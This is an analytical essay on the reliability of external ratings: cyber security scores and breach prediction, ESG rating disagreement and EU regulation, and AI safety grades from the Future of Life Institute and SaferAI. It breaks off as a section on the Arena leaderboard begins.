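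Back-checks are also more reliable when the developer doesn't expect them. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. If a model is already on sale, a back-checker can avoid giving notice by buying access like any other customer. Repeated outside audits of Facebook's live advertising system showed that it was still discriminating in job and housing ads after the company had said it would stop. For an unreleased model, the back-checker has to ask the developer for access, which gives the developer warning.

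## Cyber security scores and the breaches they are meant to predict

Firms that sell cyber security scores judge a company by what can be seen of its computers over the internet. They need no permission and give no warning, whereas an auditor in Gujarat had to enter a plant to take a sample. They can therefore rate very large numbers of companies. SecurityScorecard, one of the largest of these firms, rates more than 12 million organisations, according to *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores* (Sohval, 2024).

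Buyers mostly use the scores to check suppliers. In 2013 thieves took the card details of more than 40 million customers of the American retailer Target after stealing a password from a heating and air-conditioning contractor (Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues, *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, 2021). ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2025) reports that about 30% of reported cyber incidents involve a supplier or other business partner, and argues for scores over questionnaires. Questionnaires take suppliers a long time to fill in, and customers usually have to take the answers on trust.

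### From internet addresses to a grade

Bitsight, founded in 2011, was one of the first firms to sell these scores. Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019), in *Risky Business*, describe how it collected its data in 2015, and IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019) describes how it turned such data into a rating:

1. A researcher finds the company's main website and its subsidiaries, then searches internet registries and routing records for the addresses that belong to them. A second researcher checks the result.
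2. About once a month, scanners try to connect to those addresses and record what responds. They look for expired security certificates, outdated encryption and services that should not be open to the public, such as databases.
3. Other sources look for infected computers. Anubis Networks, a security firm, takes malicious programs apart to find out which web addresses they contact for instructions. It then registers some of those addresses itself and logs the computers that call in.
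4. Bitsight combines the results into a rating from 250 to 900, where higher is safer. The rating is a weighted average of signs of infection, which count most, how well the company maintains its systems, employees' file sharing and any past breaches.

SecurityScorecard uses more than 200 kinds of measurement. Because a large network will have more faults than a small one, it compares each company with others that have a similar number of internet addresses. For example, if companies of a certain size average four exposed remote-desktop connections, with a standard deviation of two, a company with eight is two standard deviations worse than average. SecurityScorecard weights each result by how strongly that kind of fault has correlated with past breaches, adds up the weighted results, and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F.

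Most of these faults would not let an attacker in by themselves. Sohval compares them to speeding, which insurers penalise because drivers who speed make more claims, even if speeding didn't cause a particular accident. A company that lets its certificates expire is probably careless about other things too. This theory is reasonable, but it means the score measures visible carelessness, and some of the most important kinds can't be seen from outside. In 2013, Target's own software detected an intrusion and raised an alert, but the security team didn't act on it, which no outside scan could have predicted.

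### Who pays

The main customers for these scores are companies that want to check other companies. Bitsight has listed seven of the ten largest cyber insurers and 80 Fortune 500 companies among its users. The users pay and the ratings are unsolicited, so a rated company can't shop for a lenient rater the way a bond issuer can.

Both firms also market their ratings to rated companies that want to monitor themselves. SecurityScorecard's slide presentation *The Evolution of CyberSecurity Risk Ratings* advertises a tool for planning how to raise a score, and the firm also sells help with investigating and recovering from attacks. When Keskin and colleagues asked ten vendors to score the University at Albany, where the researchers worked, only four agreed to do so without a fee. Three of those four gave a sales demonstration that projected how much the score would rise if the university adopted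 their product and recommendations.

A low score can therefore serve as a sales pitch, which gives the vendor a reason to score companies harshly before they become customers and to let their scores rise afterwards. SecurityScorecard promises in its presentation that customer relationships don't affect grades. None of the studies of whether scores predict breaches tests this promise. A researcher could test it by comparing how a vendor scores identical faults at customers and non-customers. Comparing overall scores wouldn't be enough, because customers may have fixed more faults.

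### Evidence from vendors and their partners

Bitsight's best-known study compared the ratings of 27,458 companies with 2,671 breaches over two years. Companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have had a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or higher. Bitsight ran the study itself, using a breach registry from Advisen, an insurance data firm. Bitsight's data sheet doesn't state whether the ratings predate the breaches. This omission is serious because a breach can itself lower a company's Bitsight rating.

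Verisk, a risk data company, used Bitsight's ratings to estimate the probability of a breach. According to Bitsight, the probability was below 1% for organisations rated 700 or higher and nearly 3% for those rated below 500. Bitsight's summary doesn't give the sample or the period. Bitsight has also published its own study of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The study covered hundreds of attacks over five six-month periods and found more attacks at companies with poor ratings.

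The strongest evidence from a partner comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. It matched Bitsight's ratings with companies that had bought cyber insurance through it, then counted their incidents from 2018 to 2021. The report (Bitsight hosts a copy) covers 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years, with an incident rate of 2.35%. It tests prediction because it uses ratings from the start of each year, before the incidents occurred. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) reports that Marsh McLennan chose the method independently. However, Marsh McLennan has an interest in the growth of cyber insurance, and Bitsight supplied the ratings and publicised the results.

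Bitsight's announcement stressed that the correlation was "significant", but a weak correlation can be statistically significant. An incident rate of 2.35% implies about 375 incidents, enough to make an AUC of about 0.53 statistically significant, though that is barely better than guessing. Marsh McLennan's measure, the rank-biserial correlation, is equivalent to the accuracy ratio that bond analysts use. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study*, a help page, gives the sample as 365,000 organisations, but that seems to be the number for which Bitsight supplied data, about 30 times as many as Marsh McLennan could match with insurance records.

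In August 2025 Marsh McLennan reported that organisations that regularly practise their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. The drills may not be the reason, because careful companies may be more likely to hold them. But if drills do help, a score based only on what is visible from outside leaves out useful information about internal practices.

IHS Markit, a financial data company, calls its results "independent", although it had been selling investment data based on Bitsight's ratings since 2018. Using data from January 2014 to July 2019, it grouped listed companies by how far their rating was from their industry's median and counted breaches in the following month. Lower-rated companies generally had more breaches. The pattern was clearest in North America, which had 934 breaches. Europe had so few that a single breach gave the best-rated group a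 monthly rate of 0.26%, almost the same as the worst-rated group's 0.27%.

The most striking result comes from SecurityScorecard's study, in which Sohval matched 16,583 breaches from 2019 to mid-2023 with an equal number of organisations that had no known breach and a similar-sized internet footprint. Organisations with an F were 13.8 times as likely to have had a breach as those with an A, a ratio 79% higher than under the firm's previous scoring method.

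However, SecurityScorecard appears to have tested the new weights on the same breaches it used to choose them. Sohval describes no separate set of later breaches for the test. With more than 33,000 organisations and about 200 weights, the method probably didn't fit much random noise. A bigger worry is that weights suited to the attacks of 2019 to 2023 may predict less well as attackers change their methods. The sample could also have exaggerated the difference, because the organisations without a breach came from a list of companies that SecurityScorecard's users follow, and companies whose customers are watching them may take more care. Sohval doesn't describe the same restriction for the organisations with a breach. Because half the sample had a breach by design, an insurer can't use the study to estimate how often a company with an F will have one.

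### Evidence from academic researchers

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) is the best forecasting test and one of the oldest. It used 258 measurements that anyone could make from outside an organisation, such as the share of its certificates that browsers don't trust and how often its computers appeared on lists of spam senders. It drew on more than 1,000 incident reports, training a model on incidents from the second half of 2013 and early 2014 and testing it on later ones. The model correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest.

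US government agencies partly funded the work, though two of the researchers were also affiliated with QuadMetrics, a company in the same business. The study shows that outside measurements can predict incidents, but it doesn't test any commercial score. Its accuracy may also be overstated, because the model may have learned partly to recognise the kind of organisation whose breaches become public. The victims came from public incident databases, and about 65% of the reports in the largest one were from the United States. The comparison group was a random selection from nearly three million holders of internet addresses around the world.

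Choi and Johnson (2021) tested a commercial score in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*. They compared Bitsight's ratings of 257 American hospitals that had a breach between 2014 and 2019 with those of 331 similar hospitals that didn't, using ratings from before each breach. A rating one point higher was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, so a rating 100 points higher would correspond to odds about 45% lower.

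That is useful evidence that the ratings contain information, but the paper's probabilities are easy to misuse. Hospitals rated between 300 and 400 had an estimated 38% to 49% chance of a breach in a year. The estimate at 400 has a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 74%, which is too wide to be very useful. The sample also contained far more breached hospitals than a normal group would. In *Beyond the click*, a 2025 study of tracking software on hospital websites, 3% of hospital-years included a breach. Burton repeats the 38% to 49% range in a post on Bitsight's website, *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*, without mentioning how the researchers chose the sample.

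Bitsight has also overstated what Edwards and colleagues found. Their study compares faults and file sharing at 36,982 organisations with the number of their computers in botnets, which are networks of infected machines under a criminal's control. Campanelli's *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings’ Correlation to Likelihood of Breach* presents the study as support for the company's ratings, though it tests neither the overall rating nor data breaches. Bitsight supplied the data, and Jacobs worked there at the time.

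The strongest correlation in the paper, 0.73, was between botnet infections and file sharing over BitTorrent. People often use BitTorrent for pirated films and software, and some of those files carry infections, so the link may be direct. For the other faults, such as expired certificates and exposed services, the correlations were between 0.14 and 0.18 in size. Edwards and colleagues averaged all their measurements over 2015, so these correlations are not forecasts. Botnet infections are also one of the main inputs to a Bitsight rating, so the paper mostly shows that some parts of the rating are correlated with each other.

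### What a score tells a buyer about 1,000 suppliers

Suppose a bank has 1,000 suppliers, and that the score separates them about as well as Verisk's figures suggest.

| Score | Suppliers | Chance of a breach in a year | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 3% | 3 |
| Good | 900 | 1% | 9 |

A supplier with a bad score is three times as likely to have a breach, yet nine of the twelve breaches happen at suppliers with good scores. The AUC is only 0.58, compared with about 0.94 for S&P's corporate bond ratings in 2024.

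The score can still help a bank decide which suppliers to inspect. If the bank has time to inspect 100, choosing ones with bad scores will include about three that will be breached, compared with about one if it chooses at random. But a good score should reassure the bank very little, since it lowers a supplier's estimated risk only from the average of 1.2% to 1%. If the bank stopped checking well-scored suppliers, it would overlook the group in which three-quarters of breaches occur.

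The pattern is similar in IHS Markit's data, where 379 of the 934 breaches in North America (41%) were at companies rated at or above the median for their industry.

Better predictions would help a great deal. If Liu and colleagues' model worked as well on the bank's suppliers as it did in their test, it would flag about 110 of them and predict 11 of the 12 breaches. Most of the flagged suppliers would still not be breached, so the bank could justify examining them more closely but not cancelling all their contracts.

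### Company size, unreported breaches and timing

A score could also predict breaches for reasons that have little to do with security, the most obvious being company size. Large companies have more computers to attack and more data to steal, and they tend to get lower Bitsight ratings. IHS Markit found that the largest listed companies in developed European markets averaged 605, compared with 667 for the smallest. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* reports that hospitals with a breach had nearly three times the assets of those without, and that 61% of the breached hospitals were teaching hospitals, compared with 7% of the others.

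Suppose large companies have a 4% chance of a breach and small ones 1%, and the score is related to risk only through company size. If 80% of the companies with bad scores are large, but only 20% of those with good scores are, then 3.4% of companies with bad scores will have a breach, compared with 1.6% of those with good scores. Companies with bad scores will have about twice the breach rate, even though the score is only an indirect measure of size. An insurer already knows how big its customer is, so it would learn nothing from paying for such a score.

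The better studies account for an organisation's size. SecurityScorecard matched organisations by footprint, and Choi and Johnson compared each hospital with itself in other years, when its size was usually much the same. Bitsight's data sheet describes no adjustment for size, and IHS Markit adjusted only for industry. The right measure of size is also uncertain. Intelligent Insurer's *Internet facing footprint beats revenue, industry, country for cyber underwriting measures* reported in September 2026 on research suggesting that insurers can judge exposure better from the scale and complexity of a company's internet footprint than from its revenue. If so, a score could still seem to predict breaches in a study that adjusts only for revenue, simply because it detects large networks.

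Unreported breaches can bias the results in either direction. A careless company may never notice a breach. If companies with bad scores detect only half their breaches, a true rate of 6% will look like 3%, and the score will seem less accurate than it is. But large companies hold more personal data and may have to report more breaches by law, which would make their low scores look more accurate. Hospitals are a good group to study because American law requires them to report breaches of health data that affect more than 500 people. An SEC rule has required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents since December 2023, which should give researchers better records for other industries.

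Insurance claims avoid some of this problem, since a company that wants its insurer to pay has to report the incident. But insurers may already have turned away applicants with very poor scores. That would leave a narrower range of scores in Marsh McLennan's sample and could make the score look less predictive than it is.

Choosing when to measure the score is harder. Attackers often stay inside a network for months before anyone notices, and their activity can lower the score. A low score from that period can therefore be a sign of a breach already under way rather than a prediction of one. Sohval found that the median time from a breach to its discovery was 90 days. SecurityScorecard therefore took the midpoint between the reported start and end of each breach, went back 90 days, and averaged the scores from four weeks before that date to four weeks after.

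This works for short breaches. But if a breach lasted from 1 January to 31 December, its midpoint is in early July and the scores come from March and April, at least two months after the attackers got in. If a breach lasted more than about four months, some of the scores come from after it began, and if it lasted more than about eight, all of them do. Choi and Johnson used a gap of about one month, which is enough if they knew when each breach began but probably too short if they relied on the date when the hospital reported it. Marsh McLennan's use of ratings from the start of the year is less prone to this problem, though a breach that began in November and came to light in February could still have affected the January rating.

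### Wrong addresses and conflicting scores

A score that accurately describes a set of computers can still be wrong about a company if some of those computers belong to someone else. Many organisations rent space from the same hosting company, and internet addresses pass from one organisation to another. Liu and colleagues traced the address of the defaced website of Mansfield, Ohio, to Linode, a cloud hosting firm. They couldn't separate the city's computers from those of Linode's other customers, so they used measurements of Linode's whole network. IHS Markit notes that telecoms and technology companies can receive lower ratings because of what their customers do.

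Errors can also make a company look safer. Edwards and colleagues point out that moving to cloud services may shrink the network that an outside rater can see. They considered manual checks important because one wrongly assigned incident can change an organisation's assessment. Bitsight was able to have two people check each of about 37,000 organisations. SecurityScorecard, with 12 million organisations, has to rely heavily on software that estimates who owns each address.

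Vendors often disagree. The four that scored the University at Albany gave it 482 out of 850, 540 to 570 out of 900, 6.8 out of 10 and 80 out of 100. Keskin and colleagues converted these to percentages of the maximum, which range from 57% to 80%. This understates the disagreement because not every scale starts at zero. Bitsight's lowest possible rating is 250, so its 540 to 570 is 45% to 49% of the way up its scale.

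The vendors' risk categories and rankings agreed more closely than their numerical scores. FICO classed the university as high risk, Bitsight put it in the bottom 30% of educational institutions and RiskRecon in the bottom 20%. ComplyScore gave it a B, but that score was preliminary, and the firm's full assessment relies on a questionnaire. Three of the four vendors would have given a buyer the same answer about whether to worry about the university, but if a contract required suppliers to score at least 60%, the result would have depended on the vendor.

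One university is too small a sample to measure agreement between raters, and the researchers compared the reports only with each other. They worked at the university, so they could have checked some of the findings against its records, which would have been more informative. CyberCompare asked several vendors to scan the same test domain and also found that their results differed significantly. Differences in what the scans find are more worrying than differences in weighting, because whether a server has a particular fault is a question of fact.

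### Appeals and secret methods

In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published principles for security ratings with the support of major vendors and their customers. Under them, a rated company should be able to see its rating, challenge it and supply corrections. Vendors should test their methods, give notice before changing them, and not let a company's commercial relationship with them affect its score. SecurityScorecard says it follows the principles, offers rated companies a free scorecard and responds to their feedback within 24 hours.

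Appeals are a good way to fix addresses attributed to the wrong company, because a company knows which computers it owns. But they mostly correct errors that lower a company's score. A company will complain if a vendor blames it for someone else's infected computer, but has no reason to point out a vulnerable server that the vendor missed. Scores will therefore drift upwards for companies that pay attention to them. Most of the 12 million organisations that SecurityScorecard rates probably don't know they have a score, so the errors in those scores remain.

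The principles are voluntary. Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses cyber raters as it does credit rating agencies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to manage the risks from their technology suppliers. That gives them another reason to buy scores, but the law sets no standard for their accuracy.

A company can challenge a factual error much more easily than a vendor's judgement about how much the error matters. Bitsight's formula is proprietary. SecurityScorecard explains its method in general terms, but Sohval's paper shows only part of the results behind the weights. The usual defence of secrecy is that companies would fix only what raises their scores if they knew the formula.

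Companies can improve their scores without improving their security because the scores rely so heavily on indirect signs. Replacing an expired certificate is cheap and makes a company look more careful, but it doesn't teach employees to recognise a fraudulent email. If enough companies did this, certificates would no longer show which ones were careless. Banks used the credit rating agencies' published software in much the same way when they designed mortgage securities. AI raters that keep their test questions private face a similar trade-off.

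But secrecy does little to prevent gaming when the vendors themselves help companies raise their scores. A company can use SecurityScorecard's planning tool to find out which repairs will help most without knowing the full formula. Secrecy then obstructs researchers and companies that want to dispute a score more than companies that want to game it. Secrecy may be more reasonable for signs of an active infection, since publishing exactly how a vendor detects infected computers could help criminals hide the infections.

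Liu and colleagues tested a different kind of manipulation, corrupting the incident records used to train a model. Wrongly labelling 20% of the unaffected organisations as victims made their predictions only slightly worse. The test doesn't show what would happen if thousands of companies fixed the particular faults that the model looks for.

Outsiders can test whether a score predicts breaches without knowing its formula. A vendor could record every company's score on 1 January, deposit the file with a university or regulator, and let researchers compare it with the breaches that became known over the next two or three years. Credit rating agencies already have to release their rating histories after a delay. Researchers could also check whether paying customers' scores rose faster than other companies', and whether those customers then had fewer breaches.

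## Grades for company conduct, from ESG ratings to AI safety indexes

Grades for a company's conduct are harder to check than cyber security scores, which researchers can compare with later breaches, or bond ratings, which they can compare with later defaults. Conduct grades combine dozens of indicators, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or reports accidents, into one judgement of how responsibly it behaves. No single later event would show that this judgement was wrong, so the main evidence of its validity is whether different raters agree.

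The largest market for such grades is environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors use to choose companies with, for example, low pollution, decent working conditions and well-run boards. They began in the 1980s as a service for specialised investors, including religious ones. The big bond raters Moody's and S&P each acquired an ESG rater in 2019. The users of ESG ratings usually pay for them, as with cyber security scores.

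### Why ESG raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six raters' 2014 scores for the same 924 companies. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. (The average of 0.61 in an article by MIT Sloan comes from an earlier draft with five raters.)

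If scores follow a bell curve and two raters' scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the raters will agree on which of two randomly chosen companies is better with probability ½ + arcsin(*ρ*)/π. This probability is about 68% for ESG ratings, compared with 95% for credit ratings and 50% for coin tosses. ESG raters agreed least on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. This suggests that raters may also disagree about AI companies, since AI report cards are largely about governance.

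Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into differences of scope, measurement and weight. Raters differ in scope when they include different items, for example if only one of them considers lobbying. They differ in measurement when they judge the same item in different ways. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits from workers. They differ in weight when they count the same item more or less towards the total.

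To separate measurement, scope and weight, they sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then used regression to estimate the weight each rater gave each category. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. The split depends partly on how they sorted the indicators, but a different set of categories gave consistent results.

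Raters who agreed completely on what matters would therefore still give quite different grades. Part of the reason is a halo effect, in which a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with that rater in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for the company and the category.

Forcing every rater to use one method would remove the disagreement, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. They still think the scores contain some information, particularly about how ESG performance relates to stock returns.

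### What the EU regulates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied to ESG raters since 2 July 2026. Firms already in the business had until 2 November to apply for authorisation to ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, and can keep operating while ESMA decides. For the first three years, small raters based in the EU only have to register rather than seek authorisation. ESMA can fine a rater up to 10% of its annual turnover. ESMA's *Public Statement on Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) tells anyone who republishes ratings to check after 2 November that the rater is on ESMA's public register.

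Raters must publish their methods, data sources, payment model and main conflicts of interest. They must give separate environmental, social and governance grades or disclose the weight of each in the total. They must also say whether a grade describes risks to the company's finances, the company's effects on the world, or both, since a heavy polluter can be a safe investment. If a rating is unsolicited, they must tell users whether the company took part and whether they saw its internal documents.

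A rater can't sell consulting, issue credit ratings or audit accounts, but a sister company in the same group can, because the ban applies only to the legal entity that issues the ratings. A rater can offer banking, insurance or investment services if it has safeguards. Detailed rules on this separation came out in July 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters. Analysts can't own shares in a company they rate or negotiate fees with it. Before issuing a company's first rating, the rater must give the company two working days to point out factual errors.

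The regulation prescribes no method and forbids ESMA, the European Commission and national authorities from interfering with methods or ratings. Its stated reason is that users want different things from a rating, and a variety of methods serves them better and encourages competition. This is sensible, because regulators have no equivalent of a default rate for judging which ESG rating method is best. EU law also bars ESMA from interfering with the content of credit ratings, even though those can be checked against defaults.

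Publishing the weights, however, addresses the smallest source of disagreement. Customers also get details of the indicators, which should help them see why two raters differ, though not which one is right. The Commission has until January 2029 to assess whether the regulation, including its rule against interference, has improved ratings. Britain is also introducing its own system, which will require raters to be authorised from 29 June 2028, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

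### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is built much like an ESG rating:

1. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They use company documents, news reports, other groups' test results and a 35-question survey of the companies.
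2. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain they cover. They decide for themselves how much each indicator matters.
3. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averages the experts' grades in each domain.
4. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so the four indicators of existential safety count for as much as the ten for information sharing.

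The table compares the latest scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
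| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | |

The changes at the top are too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. A change of graders could easily have caused that, since two of the eight Winter experts left and a new one joined. If four experts grade a domain and a replacement marks a company one full letter lower than the predecessor did, the company's overall score falls by about 0.04 (a quarter of a point in one domain, averaged over six). The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use.

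The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to explain this way. A company's score also depends on how much it tells the institute. The Winter edition listed ways for companies to raise their scores with "relatively modest effort", which for Meta included completing the survey. Meta completed it for the Summer edition and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, which had answered in Winter, didn't answer in Summer and fell from fourth to seventh. In information sharing, where answering the survey is itself an indicator, Meta rose from a D− to a D+ and xAI fell from a C to a D.

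The survey can't fully explain the changes in grades. Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, and DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, fell the furthest. But a company can improve its grade without making any model safer.

The institute publishes the evidence but keeps each expert's grades confidential. This may protect the experts from pressure, but outsiders can't tell whether all seven experts agreed on a C or the C is an average of As and Fs. Publishing the grades without names would let researchers measure how much the experts agree, as Berg and colleagues did for ESG raters.

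### Where SaferAI's ranking differs

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks, their written plans for handling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

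The scores were low, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 51%, which means that much of the shortfall can't be due to a lack of known solutions. Five of the twelve developers also appear in the AI Safety Index, which has its own grade for frameworks.

| Developer | SaferAI score | Index framework grade, Winter 2025 | Index framework grade, Summer 2026 | Index overall score, Winter 2025 |
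|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | 2.31 |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− | 1.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | 1.17 |

The raters disagree most about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, while the index's overall score for Google DeepMind was almost twice Meta's. A third rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in scope. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments to risk modeling and to monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The other raters also give credit for things outside the framework, such as safety research.

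That explains much of the gap in the overall scores, but not the gap in the Winter framework grades. Those grades were based on the same four headings as SaferAI's and on evidence from about the same time, yet Google DeepMind got a C+ and Meta a D+. The experts must have measured or weighted the evidence differently. Their general opinion of each company may also have influenced them, as happened with ESG raters in the halo effect, but we can't tell from the published grades. By Summer, after both companies had revised their frameworks, the gap had narrowed to a third of a letter grade.

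The gap in SaferAI's ratings is only one percentage point. The scale has few steps, and raising three criteria of average weight from 25% to 50% would add about 1.2 points to a company's total, which is more than the gap. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about scores like these.

These raters also share some material. The index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI, draws on SaferAI's evidence, and uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. Their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead is therefore weaker support than agreement among raters who had worked independently.

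The scores can also go out of date quickly. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34% for a framework from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The index criticised the replacement for weakening a commitment to pause development, but its experts still raised Anthropic's framework grade from C+ to B−. They may have thought improvements elsewhere, such as commitments to outside audits, made up for the weaker commitment.

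### Raters with a cause

The Future of Life Institute takes no payment for its grades, so a developer can't threaten to take its business to another rater. But the institute campaigns for AI regulation, and low grades support the case that companies can't regulate themselves. It can therefore gain political support when companies look unsafe, much as a security vendor sells more when everyone looks vulnerable.

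Some indicators reward companies for cooperating with the institute or supporting its aims. One records whether a company completed the institute's survey. Another gives credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A third covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, and the Winter edition advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state regulation.

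These three indicators probably don't determine the order of the leading companies. If the experts weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, the three would make up 5% of the overall score. A company with an A on all three would score only 0.2 points higher than an otherwise identical company with an F on all three, which is less than the gap between any two of the top four. This is a rough estimate because the experts may use other weights.

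Beyond those three indicators, the index also relies on a belief about AI risk when it assesses whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and whether the company has a strategy for existential ones. A company that sincerely thinks these risks are remote will do badly on both. Its low marks are deserved if the risks are serious, but otherwise they penalise the company for a correct judgement.

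The institute chose its experts partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest", which probably means that they have no ties to the rated companies. Most of the seven are academics, but Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded the nonprofit Evitable and initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Qualified experts with no opinion about AI risk would be hard to find, and a panel of developers' employees would be worse. The institute could add an expert or two who doubt that catastrophe is likely. If these experts also ranked Anthropic first and Mistral last, the ranking would be much more convincing.

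EU law doesn't deal with this kind of conflict very well. It requires ESG raters to be independent of "all political and economic influences", but it treats advocacy as a threat to an analyst's independence only where the advocacy stems from a relationship with the rated company. It also exempts nonprofits that publish ESG ratings free of charge for non-commercial purposes, though it encourages them to follow its transparency rules where they can. A campaign group that graded companies' carbon emissions on those terms could therefore ignore most of the regulation.

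The institute's money comes from donors, some of whom have had ties to AI developers. Its largest gift, in 2021, was cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave $10 million in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led an early investment round in Anthropic. The grades don't consistently favor companies with these ties, since Anthropic came first and xAI seventh, but Tallinn's investment is relevant to anyone using the index to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

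SaferAI has a more ordinary conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and then ranked that framework third of the twelve, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. G42 may have scored well because its advisers knew what a good framework should contain, but people struggle to grade their own advice impartially. To avoid this problem, the EU bars ESG raters from consulting.

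### Mistral and open-weight models

Mistral, the French developer that came last, has released the weights of many of its models, so anyone can download and run them. The index is arguably unfair to such companies. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without permission and may learn more from it than from a policy document, but none of the 37 indicators directly rewards releasing weights. One indicator puts companies that do so at a disadvantage, because it scores them on whether they stop people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (training it further). A developer has little control over that once people have downloaded the model.

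Most of the index's criteria don't depend on whether a model's weights are open. Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy, answer the survey and explain how it decides that a model is safe to release. It also promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues list it among six companies that had not done so. Meta, which has also released model weights, has a framework. The fine-tuning indicator also reflects a real danger, since a developer can't recall an open-weight model after someone has removed its safeguards.

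The reply justifies a low grade for Mistral's conduct, but it doesn't show that Mistral's models cause more harm than competitors' models. SaferAI left Mistral out because there was no framework to score, while the index gave it an F for frameworks. The F is more useful to readers, because a company that publishes nothing shouldn't look better than one that publishes a weak plan.

### What a conduct grade can claim

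Only four of the index's 37 indicators are results from standard tests of models. All four are among the nine indicators for current harms, so with equal weights they would make up about 7% of the overall score. Most of the rest describe what a company has published, promised or told the institute. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official statements are true.

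This particularly affects Chinese developers. The index attributes their grades largely to China's regulatory environment, where companies follow government rules instead of publishing voluntary frameworks. The institute gives its experts a guide to those rules, which should make the comparison fairer, but the experts will still have less evidence about a company that complies without publishing details.

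SaferAI's scores have a similar limit, because they cover what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. By contrast, a company with careful staff but a vague framework would score too low.

A high conduct grade is decent evidence that outsiders can see how a company says it manages risk and can hold it to specific promises. This is useful to a regulator, an investor or someone deciding where to work, but of little use to a school choosing between two chatbots.

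Researchers may eventually be able to test part of this. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a public record of broken promises could build up. If SaferAI's scores predict conduct, developers with higher scores should keep more of their promises. The comparison would have to account for how much each company promised, because a developer whose framework says only that it "may consider" a pause can't be found in violation for failing to pause.

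## Arena, a leaderboard that sells evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena ranks AI models by the votes of millions of users, whereas the AI Safety Index relies on the judgement of seven experts. Arena's users don't know which models they are judging when they vote. Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Arena in 2023 as a free project called Chatbot Arena. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. It now makes its money by selling evaluations, including to several of the developers it ranks.

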